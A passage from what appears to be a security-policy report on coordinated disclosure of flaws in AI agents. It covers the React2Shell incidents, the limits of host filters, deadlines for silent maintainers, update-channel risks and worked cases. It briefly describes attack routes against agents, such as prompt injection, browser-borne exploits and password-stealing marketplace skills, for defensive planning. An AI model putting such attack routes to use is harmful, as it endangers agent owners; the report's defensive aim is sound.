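JPCERT/CC, which coordinates responses to security incidents in Japan, describes attacks on one server in *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026). On the afternoon of 5 December, two days after the React2Shell flaw was announced, somebody used it to install a cryptocurrency miner. Over the next two days, other attackers added back doors that would have let them return even after the owner installed the fix. Suspicious requests came from more than 100 internet addresses in three days. The owner discovered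 the break-in when a visitor reported that somebody had replaced the website with a warning, in four languages, to fix CVE-2025-55182.

Two days' notice was enough to protect many other sites by the time the flaw was published. Davidson says the coordination had a meaningful benefit, and that some hosts protected the running program as well as filtering requests. Vercel told CyberScoop that it had blocked more than six million attempts to exploit vulnerable versions of Next.js. Many probably came from the same attackers, so the number of sites saved must be much smaller. None of these accounts mentions an attack before 3 December, so there is no sign that the notice leaked.

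The hosts' protections were also incomplete. Vercel offered $50,000 for each new way around its filter and paid $1 million for 20 of them. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* lists an additional rule to block attempts to bypass its first one. By mid-December, Unit 42 had confirmed that attacks had affected more than 60 organisations. The React team had told website owners from the start to install the fix immediately and not depend on the hosts' protections.

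Rushed protection can cause damage. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare was gradually rolling out a change that let its filter inspect more data, so that it would catch more React2Shell attacks. But an internal testing tool could not handle the larger amount, so engineers switched the tool off with a system that changed the whole network within seconds. This triggered an old programming mistake, which for about 25 minutes disrupted customers who accounted for 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handled (Cloudflare, 2025).

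Shields also can't stop every kind of attack. In May 2026 the React team and Vercel disclosed another 12 flaws, which Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) lists with the available protection. Existing filters covered one. For four others, Cloudflare could not add a filter without risking damage to ordinary websites. It was still investigating some of the rest because it had received "minimal advance notice". More notice would have given it time to investigate, but would not have let it block every flaw.

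Each additional person told about a flaw before publication can leak it. Early notice also favours large companies whose staff already know each other. Talha Tariq, Vercel's technology chief, told CyberScoop that the response had relied on personal contacts at Google, Microsoft, Amazon and other companies. He wanted a more sustainable system. The maintainer of a new agent may have no such contacts, although a coordinator such as CERT/CC could supply them. To reduce the risk of a leak, the maintainer can share only what the companies need to build a shield, and only two or three days before publication.

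Hosting companies also got three days' notice in a follow-up case. *Denial of Service and Source Code Exposure in React Server Components* (React, 2025) reports that researchers found two more flaws on 3 and 4 December, just as React2Shell became public. The React team contacted hosting companies on 8 December and published on the 11th. The timing suggests that an announcement prompts people, including some the maintainer has never heard of, to search the same code for more flaws.

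For AI agents, the right company to warn depends on the attack. If an agent runs on a rented server, the hosting company can block outside connections to it. That could have protected some owners from the OpenClaw flaw that let strangers in through a misconfigured proxy. It would not have stopped CVE-2026-25253, because that attack went through the owner's browser to a program on the owner's computer. A model company may be able to recognise a particular prompt injection in the text an agent sends it, but not an attack that bypasses the model. A marketplace can remove a malicious skill.

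Finders can't assume one company will pass a report to the others. Longpre and colleagues found that only eight of the 12 reporting systems they surveyed coordinated with other organisations. The finder or maintainer therefore has to decide who needs to know and contact each of them, or use a tool such as FLARE-AI.

### When the maintainer does not answer

A silent maintainer should not be able to keep owners uninformed indefinitely. A reasonable rule is for the researcher who reported the flaw to ask a coordinator for help after three days without an answer, and to publish protective advice after seven. The researcher would name the program, say that it has a serious unfixed flaw, and tell owners to disconnect it or stop using it.

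These periods are shorter than those in existing policies. Anthropic will wait 15 days before it contacts a coordinator. The Swiss security company modzero takes a harsher step under its *Disclosure Policy* (2019), publishing information about a flaw immediately if the maker ignores several messages over 14 days. The three- and seven-day limits are inferred from how quickly agents spread, and nobody has tested them.

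Three days is very little for someone who maintains a program in their spare time. A volunteer may be on holiday or in hospital, and public criticism could drive them away from the project. But the finder can contact a coordinator without harming the volunteer, and can tell users how to protect themselves without blaming anyone. How long the finder can wait depends more on the number of new users than on why the volunteer hasn't replied. If only 200 people use a program and nobody new is installing it, the finder can wait longer.

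The coordinator may not succeed either. CERT/CC can search for another contact or alert companies that use the code, but it can't release a new version of somebody else's project, so the finder should prepare advice that works without a fix. The coordinator can check whether that advice would protect owners, which is difficult for a finder who knows the flaw but not how people use the program.

### Ask popular agents for safe defaults and automatic updates

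The maker of an agent that is becoming popular should provide a private security contact, safe default settings, and automatic updates. A code-hosting site or marketplace could make these a condition of hosting or promoting an agent once it passes, say, 10,000 users. Silvanovich asks makers to get fixes to users faster, but the hosting condition is this report's inference.

A security contact takes minutes to set up. Safe defaults take more work and may make the agent less convenient. For example, Porter could accept connections only from its owner's computer and ask before it runs a command. Owners could change these settings, but those who never look at them would have some protection even from flaws nobody has found yet. The main drawback is that owners would have to answer more questions and might start approving everything without reading it.

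Automatic updates help owners who don't read advisories. At the speeds used in the model of harm, silent updates save Porter's 100,000 owners about two million copy-days per flaw compared with manual ones, but still take 27 days to reach half of the copies. Chrome, for example, downloads updates by itself but usually doesn't run the new version until the user restarts the browser. An agent that works all night has the same problem unless it can restart itself between tasks.

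An attacker who takes over the update channel could send malware to every owner. Strangers briefly seized Steinberger's GitHub account in January 2026. If that account alone had controlled an update channel, they could have made every copy of the agent spy on its owner. Attackers do use trusted software in this way. Prismor's *TrapDoor* links to analyses of three attacks from March 2026 alone, on the security scanner Trivy, the model gateway LiteLLM and the JavaScript library Axios.

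Automatic updates can do more harm than good. Suppose they would save 1,000 of Porter's 100,000 owners from an attack each year, but have a 2% chance per year of delivering malware to all 100,000. They would then harm an expected 2,000 owners a year, twice as many as they save, so the owners would be safer without them.

The programmer can reduce this risk by sending each update to a few owners first. Suppose 1% receive it on the first day, 10% have it by the second, and everyone else gets it on the third. If somebody notices malware on the first day, it has reached 1,000 copies instead of 100,000, and the expected number of victims falls from 2,000 to 20. For each real fix, the delay adds about 190,000 copy-days without the patch, far fewer than the 3.9 million that accumulate when the number of unpatched copies halves every 27 days.

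This protection fails if the malware stays hidden for three days, or if the attacker can change the schedule. The project should therefore require a second person to approve each release, with a signing key that nobody can reach through the GitHub account. For a hobbyist working alone, the safest compromise until a second person joins may be an agent that checks for updates, tells the owner about a serious one and stops accepting outside connections until the owner installs it.

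Cloudflare's outage shows that even a well-intentioned change can do harm if it reaches everyone at once. A gradual release would also limit the damage from a faulty fix. But if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the programmer may have to shorten the stages of the release and accept a greater risk of breaking something.

### A short decision procedure

A finder could combine the rules as follows. The numbers of days are judgements, and they should be shorter for a program that is growing quickly.

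1. Decide whether attackers need the secret. If they already have it, as with a malicious skill, tell whoever can remove the threat and publish its name and the clean-up instructions within hours. Otherwise, continue.
2. Report the flaw privately, with a tested fix if possible.
3. If nobody answers within three days, contact a coordinator. If nobody answers within seven, publish protective advice without the method.
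4. If the maintainer answers but expects to need more than a week, agree on a public notice that tells new users to wait and existing owners how to reduce the risk.
5. While the maintainer prepares the fix, contact companies that can shield users. Do not delay the release if they aren't ready.
6. Publish the corrected code, the new version and the advisory together. Keep the working exploit private for another 30 days, unless somebody else has already published one.
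7. If an attack, a leak or a second report occurs before the release, warn owners that day.

Davidson's handling of React2Shell is close to step 6. Davidson withheld the working exploit to give people time to install the fix, and released it several hours after a genuine one had begun to circulate. Many false exploits appeared during the delay, and a website owner who tested one could have wrongly concluded that the site was safe. The maintainer can reduce this problem by giving owners a harmless way to check their version.

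### Three cases

**A fix within two days.** A student reports a flaw in Porter on Monday and includes a fix. The programmer replies that evening, tests the fix on Tuesday, and on Wednesday releases the corrected code, the new version and the advisory within the same hour. The download page then offers only the new version. The student publishes the working exploit 30 days later. Early notice is unnecessary because owners wait only a day or two for the fix, and a notice would give attackers a hint before owners could install it.

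The procedure is less helpful if a second finder reports the flaw on Tuesday. Step 7 would have the programmer warn owners that day, although the fix is due on Wednesday. If Porter is growing at 13% a day, the warning could spare only about 150 new users, and it might be better to wait. But the number of exposed copies of OpenClaw rose by 177% in one day. At that rate, most of Wednesday's users would have installed the agent after Tuesday, and the warning could protect far more people than it endangers. A programmer often can't measure the growth accurately enough to know which situation applies.

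**A silent maintainer of a tool server.** A researcher finds that a server that 5,000 people have connected to their agents lets strangers read private files. The maintainer hasn't changed the code in a year and doesn't reply. The researcher contacts CERT/CC on day 3. On day 7 the researcher publicly advises users to disconnect the server, and asks the marketplaces that list it to add a warning or remove it. If somebody offers to maintain a new version, the researcher can privately give them the details and a proposed fix.

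It is unclear what to do if there is still no fix on day 30. Publishing the flaw won't lead to a faster fix from a maintainer who has left. If attackers had a 50% chance of finding the flaw by then, publishing the method would reduce the day's harm only if more than half of the remaining owners disconnected the server. Keeping the method private would protect some owners, but it would also make it harder for other programmers to check whether their own servers contain the same mistake. The researcher could publish the type of mistake and keep the working exploit private, although an AI tool might be able to work out the exploit from that alone.

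Suppose a security company discovers that a calendar skill on ClawHub steals passwords. The skill's author already knows this and doesn't need advance notice, so the company reports the skill to the marketplace and publishes its name the same day. The warning tells owners to delete the skill, look for scheduled tasks it may have created, and change their passwords from a clean computer. The company checks the next day that ClawHub has removed the skill, because reporting doesn't guarantee removal. People could still download the malicious skill omnicogg about two months after JFrog had publicly described it.

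The case is harder if the skill is popular and its author may be innocent, for example because an attacker took over the author's account and added the stealing code in an update. Naming the skill right away protects owners, but it could ruin the author's reputation, and owners who delete the latest version may reinstall it from another site. The company can name the dangerous version and say that somebody may have hijacked the account. If it can't tell when the theft began, it has to warn everyone who has ever installed the skill, including people who may have lost nothing.
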